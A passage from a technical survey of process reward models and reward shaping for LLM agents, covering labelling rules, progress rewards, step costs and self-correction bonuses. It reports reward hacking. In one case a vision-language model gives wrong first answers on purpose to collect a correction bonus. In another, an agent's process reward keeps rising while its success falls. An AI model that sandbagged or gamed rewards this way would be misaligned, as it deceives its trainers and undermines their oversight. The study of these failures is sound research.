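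The paper proposes two rules for labelling steps after an error. Under error propagation, a step that builds on the mistake is also incorrect. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. OpenAI's o1 model applied the rules to produce 1.7 million labels, and human checkers agreed with 96.3% of its judgements on a test set. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) trained on the labels reached a step-level F1 of 0.828, against 0.768 for the best existing PRM. The comparison probably favours the new PRM somewhat, because o1 also helped label the test steps.

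When the new PRM chose the best of 64 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem test, 81.6% of its choices were right, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. Much of this benefit seems to have come from having more labels. In a control experiment, *Beyond the First Error* trained one PRM on full solutions and another on solutions cut off at the first error, with extra solutions added to equalize the number of labels. Both scored 79.2% on the 500-problem test. On a harder test of 30 competition problems, the full-solution PRM scored 23.3% and the other 16.7%, a difference of two problems. Labels after the first error therefore seem about as useful for choosing answers as other labels. The paper didn't test whether training on them would make a model correct itself more often, because it used its PRM only to choose solutions and guide searches.

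The cessation rule also has a gap when the steps are actions. In mathematics, a model can drop a bad argument and start again, and nothing carries over. In run C, the agent also starts again, by enabling roaming on the travel line, but it leaves its earlier change to the home line in place. Read literally, the rule labels that command correct because it is a new approach free of error, just as it would label the undo in run B correct.

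Other labelling instructions answer the question differently. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects besides mathematics, says that a good step can correct an earlier mistake. *OPV* (2025) is more lenient and treats the original step as correct if the solution later revises it accurately. The table applies four rules to the roaming example, though they were designed for written reasoning.

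| Labelling rule | Mistaken command in run B | Undo in run B | Incorrect actions in run B | Incorrect actions in run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after an error is incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | 6 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| Labels stop at the first error | Incorrect | No label | 1 | 1 |
| A correction or a new approach ends the error | Incorrect | Correct | 1 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| A step corrected later counts as correct | Correct | Correct | 0 of 8 | 1 of 7 |

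Only the last rule gives run B fewer incorrect actions than run C, because it doesn't count the mistake at all. That may be reasonable for a slip in a proof. But if an agent emailed the wrong person and then sent an apology, the rule would count that first email as no worse than a correct one.

*BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, has a rule that might suit actions better. A valid step isn't wrong merely because another step is, but it can be wrong if something it requires hasn't happened. Under this rule, a labeller could mark run C down for closing the conversation while roaming is still on for the home line, provided the instructions require the account to be in order first.

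To test which rule a PRM has learned, a developer can give it the record of run B up to the mistaken command, then compare its score for the undo with its score for enabling roaming on the travel line and moving on. Both options follow the same mistake, so the comparison leaves out any penalty for the mistake itself.

### When a later repair hides the mistake

Automatic labels can have the opposite fault and mark a wrong step as right. The usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model write several continuations from a step and counts how many reach the known answer. A soft label is the fraction that succeed. A hard label is "correct" if at least one does. If each continuation has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that a step gets a "correct" hard label from eight continuations is

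**1 − (1 − p)⁸**

If an agent that has just changed the wrong phone line still finishes the task properly 30% of the time (p = 0.30), the mistaken command will get the hard label "correct" 94% of the time. The method also makes the reverse error on difficult tasks, where a sound undo that leaves only a 5% chance of success will be labeled "incorrect" about two times in three.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in mathematics. A second language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revises or rejects the step being labeled. A continuation that does so counts as a failure for that step. The correction can still get a good label, because the continuations that follow it do not need to reject it. This gives the labels we would want for run B, with the mistake marked incorrect and the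 undo marked correct.

Measured against human labels, the relabelling raised F1 from 0.521 to 0.685 when one model wrote the continuations, and by smaller amounts when other models did. Training PRMs on the new labels raised their average F1 on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, from 30.4 to 44.3. It reached 57.4 when Xie and colleagues added a second technique, in which the PRM repeatedly replaces labels that strongly conflict with its own predictions. About half of the 27-point gain came from the relabelling. However, ProcessBench scores only whether a PRM finds the first error, so these results show that the PRM got better at finding mistakes but don't show whether it gives credit for fixing them.

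### Labelling the chance of success

Monte Carlo estimates make poor correctness labels because they measure how likely the model is to succeed from a given point. A developer can instead train a PRM on them to predict the chance of success after an action, as Choudhury (2025) does with AgentPRM in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*. The training target for an action is the average final reward of all recorded attempts that took it from the same state.

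Suppose an agent has a 0.80 chance of success before it enables roaming on the wrong line, 0.30 just after, and 0.75 once it has switched roaming off again. The mistake changes the chance by −0.50 and the undo by +0.45. That gain is the undo's advantage in the textbook sense, and it stays the same if the attempt later fails because of an unrelated phone setting. Together the two actions lose 0.05, so the agent still does better by getting the line right the first time. (Paying the agent for such changes directly is a form of potential-based reward.)

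The figures depend on how often the agent undoes its mistakes, because the 0.30 chance of success after the mistake already includes the possibility that the agent will undo it. If the agent succeeds 75% of the time after undoing the error and 20% of the time after leaving it, a chance of 0.30 means it undoes the error in about 18% of attempts. If it learns to undo the error in 90% of attempts, the chance after the mistake rises to about 0.70 and the undo gains only 0.055. The smaller gain is fine in itself, because by then the agent needs little encouragement. But the mistake also lowers the chance of success by only about 0.10, instead of 0.50, and a PRM trained on the agent's earlier attempts will get both numbers wrong.

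Value labels also miss any error that the final check misses, so the undo doesn't earn a higher label if the check doesn't cover the home line. A person or model labelling correctness could still notice the wrong line number.

Estimating the value of an undo also requires data. Choudhury defines the state as the full history of actions and observations, so an attempt that made an error and undid it is never in the same state as one that made no error, even if their environments are now identical. The estimate has to come from other attempts with the same history, or from what the PRM has learned from similar ones. *PGPO* matches states by the latest observation only, so it would treat the two attempts as being in the same state.

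On ALFWorld, three rounds of AgentPRM training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%. Unlike the mathematics results, these results involve actions in an environment, but the experiments did not measure undoing separately. In one run with a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while its process reward kept rising. A developer who watched only the process reward would have thought the agent was still improving.

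### Agents that operate screens

For agents that click and type in ordinary software, the value of an action often becomes clear only later. *StainFlow* (Hao, Hao et al., 2026) and *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu et al., 2026) criticize the two usual ways of scoring such actions. One gives the judge a fixed window of neighbouring steps, which can omit necessary evidence or bury it among irrelevant screenshots. The other gives credit for reaching reference milestones, which undervalues agents that take a different route.

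Both criticisms plausibly extend to backtracking. If an agent opened the wrong page ten steps ago, a judge with a five-screenshot window sees it press "back" but not the mistake that prompted it. Returning to an earlier page may also reach no new milestone and so earn no reward. *StainFlow* avoids fixed windows by tracking when items relevant to the task appear and change, but it reserves part of its reward for steps that establish a new fact about the task. An undo that only restores an earlier state might not earn that part.

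Shang and colleagues divide each attempt into groups of consecutive actions that serve the same subgoal, based on what the agent wrote at each step. A model then judges whether each action took effect and whether it was useful in the context of its group. A fixed table converts the two answers into a score from 0 to 1. The model's instructions list successful recovery from an error as useful. A direct, effective recovery scores 0.8, and a harmful action scores 0.

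The action's score is then scaled by the score of its group:

**reward = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)**

In one of the paper's examples, an agent filling a spreadsheet column clicks in the wrong place and opens a different screen. It presses Escape to get back, but the attempt to fill the column fails and it has to try again. The judge correctly labels the misclick harmful and the Escape press useful, but it labels the group of actions merely exploratory because the column is still empty. Pressing Escape scores 0.37 if the group counts as at least partly complete (a group score of 0.4) and 0.08 if the group counts as failed (a group score of 0). It would score 0.80 in a fully successful group. An undo still scores above the mistake it reverses, but it loses most of its score when the rest of the attempt goes badly.

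In training, the method standardizes these rewards across all steps of the attempts at a task and adds half of the result to the GRPO advantage. This adjustment can be larger than the one from *TRIAGE*'s role judge, which was at most 0.2 before whitening. But if half of the attempts pass, an undo in a failed attempt has a GRPO advantage of −1, so it gets positive credit only if its reward is more than two standard deviations above average. If every attempt fails, the GRPO advantage is zero and any undo with an above-average reward gets positive credit.

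Adaptive groups made the judge more accurate overall. The researchers tested the same judge with three ways of dividing an attempt, on a benchmark where people had marked important good and bad actions.

| Context for judging an action | Overall accuracy | Good actions accepted | Bad actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 73.4% | 97.3% | 47.0% |
| The whole attempt as one group | 75.4% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
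| Adaptive groups | 81.2% | 88.5% | 73.2% |

These figures do not support the idea that fixed windows unfairly penalize backtracking. With fixed windows, the judge rejected only 2.7% of good actions, and its main error was approving bad ones. Adaptive groups corrected much of that error but rejected 11.5% of good actions. The benchmark does not report results for undos separately, so the judge may have accepted them more or less often than other good actions.

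Shang and colleagues also examined 65 of their judge's mistakes. The most common cause, accounting for 41.5% of them, was that the judge did not know the software and mistook a wrong menu for the right one. A judge that makes this mistake might well penalize an agent for backing out of the wrong menu. On a second benchmark, where people had labelled every step, only 31% of the steps the method flagged as errors were actually errors.

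Agents trained with the method's rewards averaged 34.5% success on tasks in three desktop applications, compared with 30.4% for agents trained with outcome rewards alone. On the 65 tasks left out of training, the rates were 9.2% and 6.2%, or about six tasks against four. In the presentation software, agents trained with adaptive groups succeeded on 43.3% of tasks and those trained with fixed windows on 38.1%, though repeated evaluations of the same agent varied by 2 to 5 points. Better step scores may have produced these gains by discouraging bad clicks, by encouraging recovery from them, or both. Separating the two effects would require counting how often each agent made errors and how often it then undid them.

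## Checking progress rewards and step costs

Instead of judging each action, a developer can measure how far the task has progressed and pay the agent for changes in that measure. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which behaviour earns the most. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. An action that takes the agent from state s to state s′ earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

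**γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1 this is just the change in potential. Over a whole run, the potential of each state along the way counts once as a gain, when the agent arrives, and once as a loss, when it leaves. These terms cancel, so the total is the last potential minus the first. With γ below 1 the terms still cancel, because the training discounts each later payment by the same factor.

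*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) states the resulting theorem for tasks of limited length. If the final potential is always zero, every run from the same starting point gets the same total addition, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did, so the addition can't change which policy is best. For this to hold, the potential must depend only on the state (and possibly the time), not on the route the agent took to it, and must be zero at the end of failed runs as well as successful ones. The shaping and the training must also use the same discount factor, γ. If a developer shapes with γ = 0.95 but trains without discounting, an action that leaves the potential at 0.4 gets 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.02, a step cost that grows as the task progresses.

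Under this guarantee, exact shaping adds the same constant to every attempt's reward. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the constant has no effect if each attempt gets a single advantage. Exact shaping can therefore help GRPO only if training gives different steps different credit.

### Four ways to pay for progress

Suppose an agent is repairing a program, and the potential is the share of the program's ten tests that pass. In a clean run, the potential goes 0, 0.4, 1.0. In a second run, an edit breaks two tests, and the agent reverts it and then finishes, giving 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 1.0. In a third, the agent patches a flawed design until six tests pass, removes it, which leaves two passing, and then passes all ten with a new design, giving 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 1.0.

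The table shows what each run earns with γ = 1. It leaves out the final reset to zero, which would subtract 1.0 from every run's total under the first rule.

| What the developer pays for | Clean run | Error, then undo | False progress, then rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change, up or down | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gains only | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| New highs, minus any losses | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
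| New highs only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Scoring every change in progress, whether up or down, is neutral, since the agent loses 0.2 for the error and regains it by undoing the error. Scoring only gains rewards the agent for breaking things and fixing them. Each cycle earns 0.2, so five cycles earn as much as the whole task. Under the third rule, the agent is penalized for the error but gets nothing for returning to a level it had already reached. A scheme that combines one-time milestone bonuses with a penalty for each setback works this way.

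The last rule gives the same totals as the first only because all three runs finish. If the agent breaks two tests and stops at 0.2, it keeps the full 0.4 it earned earlier. The last rule doesn't subtract reward for the damage or add any for undoing it.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in reward functions that language models wrote for small agents in grid worlds and simulated robots. A common fault was "reward flooding", in which shaping rewards pile up without the agent completing the task. The paper notes that giving a milestone bonus only once prevents this but can still change which runs score best, and that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs. On one grid-world task, agents succeeded 64% of the time with no shaping and 38% with a reward function written in one attempt, though results varied widely between training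 runs. On another, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with a function that the language model had revised using training diagnostics. Progress rewards can therefore make a hard task learnable, but their effect depends heavily on the details of the rule.

### When undoing looks like a loss

Rewarding every change in progress is neutral over the whole third run, but the step that removes the flawed design earns −0.4. A training method that counts only the next step's reward would teach the agent to leave the design alone, because that earns zero. The theorem doesn't prevent this because it concerns total reward, not the reward for the next step. A method that counts all later rewards would credit the removal with −0.4 + 0.8 = +0.4. If the flawed design could never pass more than six tests, leaving it alone would still earn zero, so this method would favor removing it.

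Using the estimated chance of finishing as the potential, instead of the share of tests passed, would also help. The share of tests passed rose while the agent was pursuing a design that led to a dead end. The estimated chance of finishing would have fallen then, so removing the design would have brought little or no penalty.

*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to such an estimate by using hindsight. After each attempt, the agent sees the outcome and estimates how far the task had progressed at every step. Training then rewards the agent in proportion to the change from one estimate to the next. In a pilot on WebShop, asking GPT-5.1 to judge its progress as it went lowered its success rate from 42.8% to 36.3%, while giving it examples annotated in hindsight raised the rate to 47.3%. In one case, a model without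 such examples estimated its progress at 80% because it thought it had already selected a colour, and the estimate with the examples was 45%.

Training with these rewards raised WebShop success by 5.8 to 11.6 points over baseline training, depending on model size. The reward omits the discount factor γ, although the method's step-level credit includes a discount. If that discount were 0.95, an agent that lost 0.2 for an error would regain only 0.19 by repairing it one step later. A bigger concern is that the agent's own estimates help determine its reward, so a developer should check some of them against the environment.

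### Measuring progress against a hidden answer

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimates by building tasks backwards from a known answer. For each of 1,170 computing and mathematics tasks, a program generates a complete, correct set of data, such as a retailer's customers, products and transactions. It writes the data to files, corrupts them, recording how, and gives the agent the corrupted files. Because the program keeps the original, it can compare the agent's workspace with the correct intermediate results after every turn.

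The potential is a weighted sum over parts of the task:

**Φ(s) = Σ wᵥ · c̃ᵥ(s)**

The weights wᵥ add up to 1. Each part gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the current workspace matches the answer. The value c̃ᵥ is the lowest score among that part and everything it depends on, so a correct summary built on a wrong table scores 0.

The potential falls when the agent destroys finished work, because the program recalculates it from the workspace each time. Suppose tables X and Y each have a weight of 0.3, and a report that depends on both has a weight of 0.4. With both tables perfect and the report half right, the potential is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the agent then overwrites table Y with one that scores 0.2, the report's credit also drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the potential falls to 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.44. Restoring the table recovers the lost 0.36. Before accepting a task, the researchers'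 software checks that the task's potential rises along a reference solution and falls when work is undone. It also checks that 14 ways of gaming the score, such as submitting empty output, earn zero.

The total reward for an attempt is

**R = 1 (if the agent submits a workspace that passes) + 0.25 · Φ(final workspace)**

The intermediate changes cancel, so two agents that submit the same workspace get the same reward even if one made an error and undid it. But the potential covers only the outputs the task asks for, so damage elsewhere would not lower the reward, as with the home line in the roaming example.

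This reward keeps the final potential instead of setting it to zero, which breaks one condition of the theorem. Hu and colleagues did this so that the model could learn from groups in which every attempt fails. They ran a group of eight attempts at each of 12 versions of a data-warehouse task, first with an untrained model and then with a trained one. None of the 192 attempts passed, so the model would have learned nothing from a reward for the final result. The potential varied between attempts in all 24 groups.

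A passing attempt still earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, but a policy that passes less often can earn more on average. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures end at a potential of 0.9, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures end at 0.1. The first earns about 0.33 on average and the second 0.27. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

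Keeping the final potential also slightly discourages tearing out flawed work. Suppose an agent is stuck at 0.6 with a design that cannot pass. Leaving the design in place earns 0.15. Tearing it out earns 1.25 if the rebuild passes and 0.05 if the agent gets stuck at 0.2, so tearing it out has the higher expected reward only if the rebuild has more than about an 8% chance of passing. If only the final result were rewarded, any chance above zero would justify tearing it out.

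During training, each turn gets credit for everything that follows it. If an agent causes damage that lowers the potential from 0.4 to 0.2, undoes it and then gets no further, the undo gets 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the agent leaves the damage and gets no further, that turn gets zero. The method then subtracts the group's average for that turn number, so the undo can still get negative credit, but it gets more than leaving the damage would. A reward for the final result would have given both the same credit.

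Hu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on 18 long tasks from a separate benchmark. Its success rate per attempt rose from 12% to 16%, and the number of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from three to five. They compared different rewards using a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward | Mean score | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
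|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Final result only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Final result plus changes in potential | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |
| Final result plus the potential itself, each turn judged alone | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |

Rewarding progress seems to have helped, since training on the final result alone did not change the mean score. The case for rewarding changes in the potential rather than its level is weaker, because both gave the same mean score and the other difference is a single task. Rewarding the level made attempts longer, and more of them reached the length limit before submitting. It also has the one-step problem, since an agent that removes a flawed design goes from a turn rewarded 0.6 to one rewarded 0.2. The researchers did not count how often agents damaged or restored their work, so the gains may have come from faster progress rather than better repairs.

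### Charging for loops and extra calls

Agents waste many steps. In tests on a Chinese shopping site by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TGPO*, an untrained web agent took 14.3 steps per task on average, of which 5.0 were redundant. Their training method merges identical pages from different attempts into a tree, then scores each action partly by how direct the route is:

**shortest possible route ÷ (steps taken so far + fewest steps still needed)**

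It multiplies this score by a weight α between 2 and 5, and subtracts 1 if the agent has gone around a loop. The paper notes that corrections appear in the tree as loops, but lists no exception for them.

Suppose a task needs at least six steps, and the agent opens a wrong page on its third. It can press "back", which leaves four steps to go, or click further into the wrong section, which leaves six. If the loop penalty falls on the action that closes the loop, the scores are:

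| Fourth action | Route score | Loop penalty | Total with α = 2 | Total with α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "back" | 0.75 | −1 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Click further into the wrong section | 0.60 | 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 |

The totals leave out two rewards, for well-formed and effective actions, which would be the same for both. The route score correctly favours going back, but the loop penalty outweighs it. The method trains on pairs of actions taken from the same page, so these scores would teach the agent to prefer the deeper click. Exempting the first return from a newly visited page from the loop penalty would fix this and still penalize repeated loops.

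The method raised success on the shopping site from 36.7% to 78.6% and cut redundant steps from 5.0 to 1.0 per task. Most of the gain in success came from an initial round of training on examples, which reached 70.3% by itself. Chen and colleagues did not test the loop penalty separately or report how many of the redundant steps were corrections, so redundant steps may have fallen because agents looped less, went back less often after errors, or made fewer errors.

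*ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes tool calls at two stages. The first is when example attempts are prepared for fine-tuning, where a language model gives each tool call 1 if it was necessary and 0 if it was redundant. The model is instructed to give 0 to calls with wrong parameters and to retries after clear errors, and to allow retries only after temporary faults such as timeouts. If it applies this literally, it might give 0 to a retry that corrects the parameters, even though another instruction counts any call the task needs as necessary. The instructions do not mention undoing. In the roaming example, the model could easily call the undo redundant, because the customer's data would work without it. The effect on an attempt's overall score is small, since this conciseness score is only one of seven equally weighted parts.

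The second charge comes in reinforcement learning, where the reward combines the share of sub-tasks solved with the number solved per tool call. Apart from a tiny constant, it simplifies to

**2 × sub-tasks solved ÷ (sub-tasks required + tool calls made)**

An agent that solves four sub-tasks in four calls earns 1.0. If it also makes one wrong call, it earns 8/9 ≈ 0.89, and if it then uses another call to undo the mistake, it earns 0.80. Undoing the mistake therefore lowers the reward by 0.09 if the damage would not have affected any sub-task's result. If the damage would have caused one sub-task to fail, leaving it would earn 6/9 ≈ 0.67, so undoing it raises the reward. The penalty for an undo is larger on shorter tasks, at 0.17 with one sub-task and 0.04 with ten. This matters less in the paper's own training environments, where the tools mostly return answers to questions, so a wrong call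 usually leaves nothing to undo.

Tian and colleagues also provide the best evidence that agents need some such cost. When they rewarded only the share of sub-tasks solved, the agent made more and more calls until training collapsed. When they rewarded only the number solved per call, the agent made fewer and fewer calls and training collapsed again. This is unsurprising, because solving one sub-task with one call scores as well as solving four with four. The combined reward kept training stable, and a 32-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-Bench rose from 52.3 after fine-tuning to 63.7 after training with that reward.

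Hard limits can also penalize revision. Tian and colleagues allow 32 turns per attempt in training, and Hu and colleagues allow 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens. Before training, Hu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model ran out of tokens without submitting in 52% of its attempts. A complete workspace earns 1.25 if the agent submits it and 0.25 if it doesn't, so an agent that uses up the last of its budget on a repair can lose four-fifths of the reward.

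### What length penalties remove from reasoning

Length penalties on written reasoning depend on the amount of text, so the evidence about them concerns checking and rethinking, not undoing actions. In the simplest form, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small amount per token, and a wrong answer receives 0.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, measured how much of this text is repetition by locating the point in each solution where the model first reached its final answer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 40% of the reasoning came after that point, in both right and wrong solutions. On one set of mathematics problems, the first complete answer matched the final one 95.8% of the time, so the later checking changed the answer in about one solution in 24.

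This repetition can reduce accuracy as well as increase computing time. Of the solutions that exceeded a limit of 8,192 tokens, 23% had already reached the right answer but were cut off before giving it.

Chang and colleagues' remedy penalizes only the text after the final answer first appears. If a model reaches a wrong answer, rethinks and settles on a different one, the rethinking is free. If it doubts a right answer and then returns to it, the model pays for the doubts. They compared the trained model with others whose developers had penalized length in general:

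| Model | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Share after the final answer first appears |
|---|---|---|
| L1-Max | 2,102 | 27.8% |
| DLER-R1 | 2,129 | 23.0% |
| Laser-DE | 2,417 | 20.3% |
| APR | 2,011 | 14.2% |

General penalties thus cut some repetition but leave much of it, and they also shorten the earlier reasoning. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,500 tokens before the answer for L1-Max and 1,700 for APR. That earlier part contains the working, the checks on individual steps and any abandoned approaches. Chang and colleagues did not count these separately, so their figures don't show how much useful backtracking the penalties removed. APR, which targets repetition, averaged about 52% accuracy across five sets of problems, while DLER-R1 averaged about 55% with answers of similar length.

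*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain penalty can do real harm. The researchers started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Chang and colleagues. The table gives the model's accuracy after three kinds of training, with average tokens in brackets.

| Problems | No length penalty | Plain penalty | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 85.1% (1,921) | 76.1% (421) | 85.0% (1,211) |
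| MATH500 | 86.1% (4,166) | 84.3% (3,069) | 86.2% (3,248) |
| AMC23 (competition) | 76.1% (6,953) | 74.5% (5,336) | 76.3% (5,556) |
| AIME25 (harder competition) | 25.0% (11,202) | 23.3% (10,160) | 26.5% (9,616) |

Accuracy fell by far the most on the easiest problems, although Peng and colleagues emphasize the damage on hard ones. On the easiest problems, the plain penalty shortened the text by 78% and lowered accuracy by nine points. A second model lost ten points on the same problems. To shorten the text that much, the penalty must have removed more than repetition.

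Their explanation is that wrong answers, which earn zero, lower the group average and make correct answers look too long by comparison. But subtracting an average doesn't by itself change which answers training favours in the long run. A simpler explanation is that a per-token penalty narrows the reward gap between a long correct answer and a wrong one. At 0.05 per thousand tokens, a correct answer of 20,000 tokens earns nothing.

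### Penalties that depend on difficulty

The adjusted penalty in the table applies only to correct answers. It compares the length of each one with other correct answers to the same problem, and is scaled by the share of attempts that succeeded. If two of eight attempts are correct, the penalty is a quarter of its full strength. In mathematics, this version used about 20% fewer tokens on average while keeping accuracy at or near the level reached without a penalty.

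*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo et al., 2026) also uses a problem's success rate to reduce the penalty on correct answers, but it applies the full penalty to wrong ones. The penalty starts near the length limit and rises from 0 to 1 as an answer approaches it. Suppose a model is working on a problem that one attempt in eight solves, and a long attempt would end halfway through the penalty zone. A correct answer would earn 1 − 0.5/8 ≈ 0.94, and a wrong one would earn −0.5. If a short attempt has a 5% chance of success, the long one is worth making only if its chance exceeds 38%. That threshold would be 55% without the reduction for correct answers, and 5% with no length penalty. The reduction therefore removes less of the pressure to stop early than it appears to, because the model has to stop or continue before the outcome is known.

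The trained model's answers were 30–50% shorter than its base model's, and it was more accurate on four benchmarks. The base model had received no reinforcement learning, so these differences could be due to the penalty or to other parts of the training.

A developer could also scale a step cost by the success rate, but this would do little for the roaming example because enabling roaming is easy and most attempts would pass. If seven of eight attempts passed, a step cost of 0.05 would fall only to about 0.044. An agent that had changed the wrong line would still lower its reward by undoing the change whenever the grader did not check that line. The success rate reflects how hard the task is, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular attempt contains a mistake that needs repair.

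## Rewarding corrections without rewarding deliberate mistakes

A bonus for repairs is the obvious remedy for a scheme that discourages them, but it could teach the agent to make mistakes so that it can repair them. An agent can exploit a progress reward that counts only gains in a similar way, by breaking things and then fixing them. Most of the evidence on repair bonuses comes from question answering, where a mistake changes nothing outside the text.

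### A bonus for improving on the first answer

The best-known version is SCoRe, a method that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues presented in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A model answers a problem, reads an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again without being told whether the first answer was right. Rewarding only the second answer didn't teach the model to correct itself. Both answers improved, but the second gained no more than the first, because the model learned to leave its first answer unchanged. On the training problems, a model that answers correctly and repeats its answer gets the same reward as one that makes a mistake and fixes it.

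SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. Stage I rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model if its first answers drift from the untrained model's, so the model can raise its reward only by improving its second answers. Stage II rewards both answers. The rewards r₁ and r₂ are each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second answer also gets a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁). The table gives accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

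| Training | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Training on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The bonus added 1.8 points to final accuracy, or nine more problems solved, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the method. On a coding test, the trained model went from 52.4% on its first answer to 64.6% on its second, while the untrained model went from 53.7% to 56.7%.

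### When a deliberate mistake pays

The total reward for the two answers in Stage II is

**r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂**

| First answer, second answer | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When α is above 1, getting the first answer right lowers the total reward for any given second answer. A model that gives the right answer twice gets a reward of 2. If it instead makes a deliberate mistake and then fixes it with probability f, it gets (1 + α)f on average, which is more than 2 when f is above 2/(1 + α). Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, so the model needs only about an 18% chance of fixing the mistake to do better by making it.

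Their model nonetheless showed no sign of making deliberate mistakes, since its first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. What protected it was the way the method assigns credit. If later rewards count toward the first answer with a discount factor γ, the first answer's credit is

**(1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂**

SCoRe sets γ to 0, so the first answer earns only r₁, its reward for being right. The bonus affects only the second answer, and by then r₁ is fixed. Whether the first answer was right or wrong, a right second answer therefore earns 11 more than a wrong one, rather than the usual 1.

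Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. This test provides little evidence about deliberate mistakes, because they are rewarded only when γα is above 1, and here it was 0.8. A developer who used the same formula with α = 10 in GRPO would be well above that threshold, because GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole run and so credits the first answer with the full bonus.

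Another fix is to change the formula itself. It resembles potential-based shaping with one term missing, because the model receives α for changing a wrong answer to a right one but not for being right at the start. Adding αr₁ for the first answer would make the total r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, and a deliberate mistake would then always lower the total by 1.

### When the bonus reaches the first answer

Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, observed the exploit in training. Their 8-billion-parameter vision-language model writes both answers in one response, separated by a marker, and the whole response gets one advantage.

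They first rewarded only the final answer, giving 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Accuracy before and after the marker stayed nearly identical throughout training. They then tried a reward from earlier work that gave 1.0 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers and −0.25 for a right answer followed by a wrong one. After about 200 steps, the model began to give wrong first answers on purpose. In one geometry problem, it worked out that a line was 10 units long, checked this, noted that the correct option was B, and answered D. After the marker, it repeated its working, answered B and received the full reward. The training became unstable, and the model's reasoning eventually got worse.

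This reward is SCoRe's formula with α = 5/3, scaled down so that its maximum is 1. So a model exploited a much smaller bonus than the one SCoRe used safely. The experiments differ in other ways, but the result is what the credit formula predicts.

Standardizing advantages may explain why the exploit took 200 steps to appear. Suppose all eight responses to a problem end with the right answer, but four of them started with a wrong one. Those four get a reward of 1.0 and the others get 0.75, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into advantages of +1 and −1. As a model improves, more groups end entirely right, and in those groups only the correction bonus separates the responses. Making the bonus smaller would not help there, because standardization would scale the difference back up.

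### Hiding the first answer from the bonus

Ding and colleagues kept the reward that had failed but changed which parts of the response it trains. The first stage of training ignores the first answer, except for a penalty on drifting from the original model. The second stage includes the first answer only if both answers are right or both are wrong. Training therefore never rewards a wrong first answer for being fixed later.

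Examples of successful correction were also scarce. Even with a prompt that encouraged correction, fewer than 1% of responses turned a wrong answer into a right one. To create more examples, the researchers used a method they call Octopus. They split eight responses to each problem at the marker and paired every first part with every second part, which gives 64 pairs. From these they filled out a training group of 16, with half ending right and half ending wrong where possible, and preferred pairs that go from wrong to right.

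| Training | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the two-answer format only | 63.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 8 responses per problem | 66.6 |
| Octopus without recombined pairs | 67.4 |
| Octopus with pairs chosen at random | 68.6 |
| Octopus without the first stage | 69.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 16 responses per problem | 70.7 |
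| Octopus | 71.7 |

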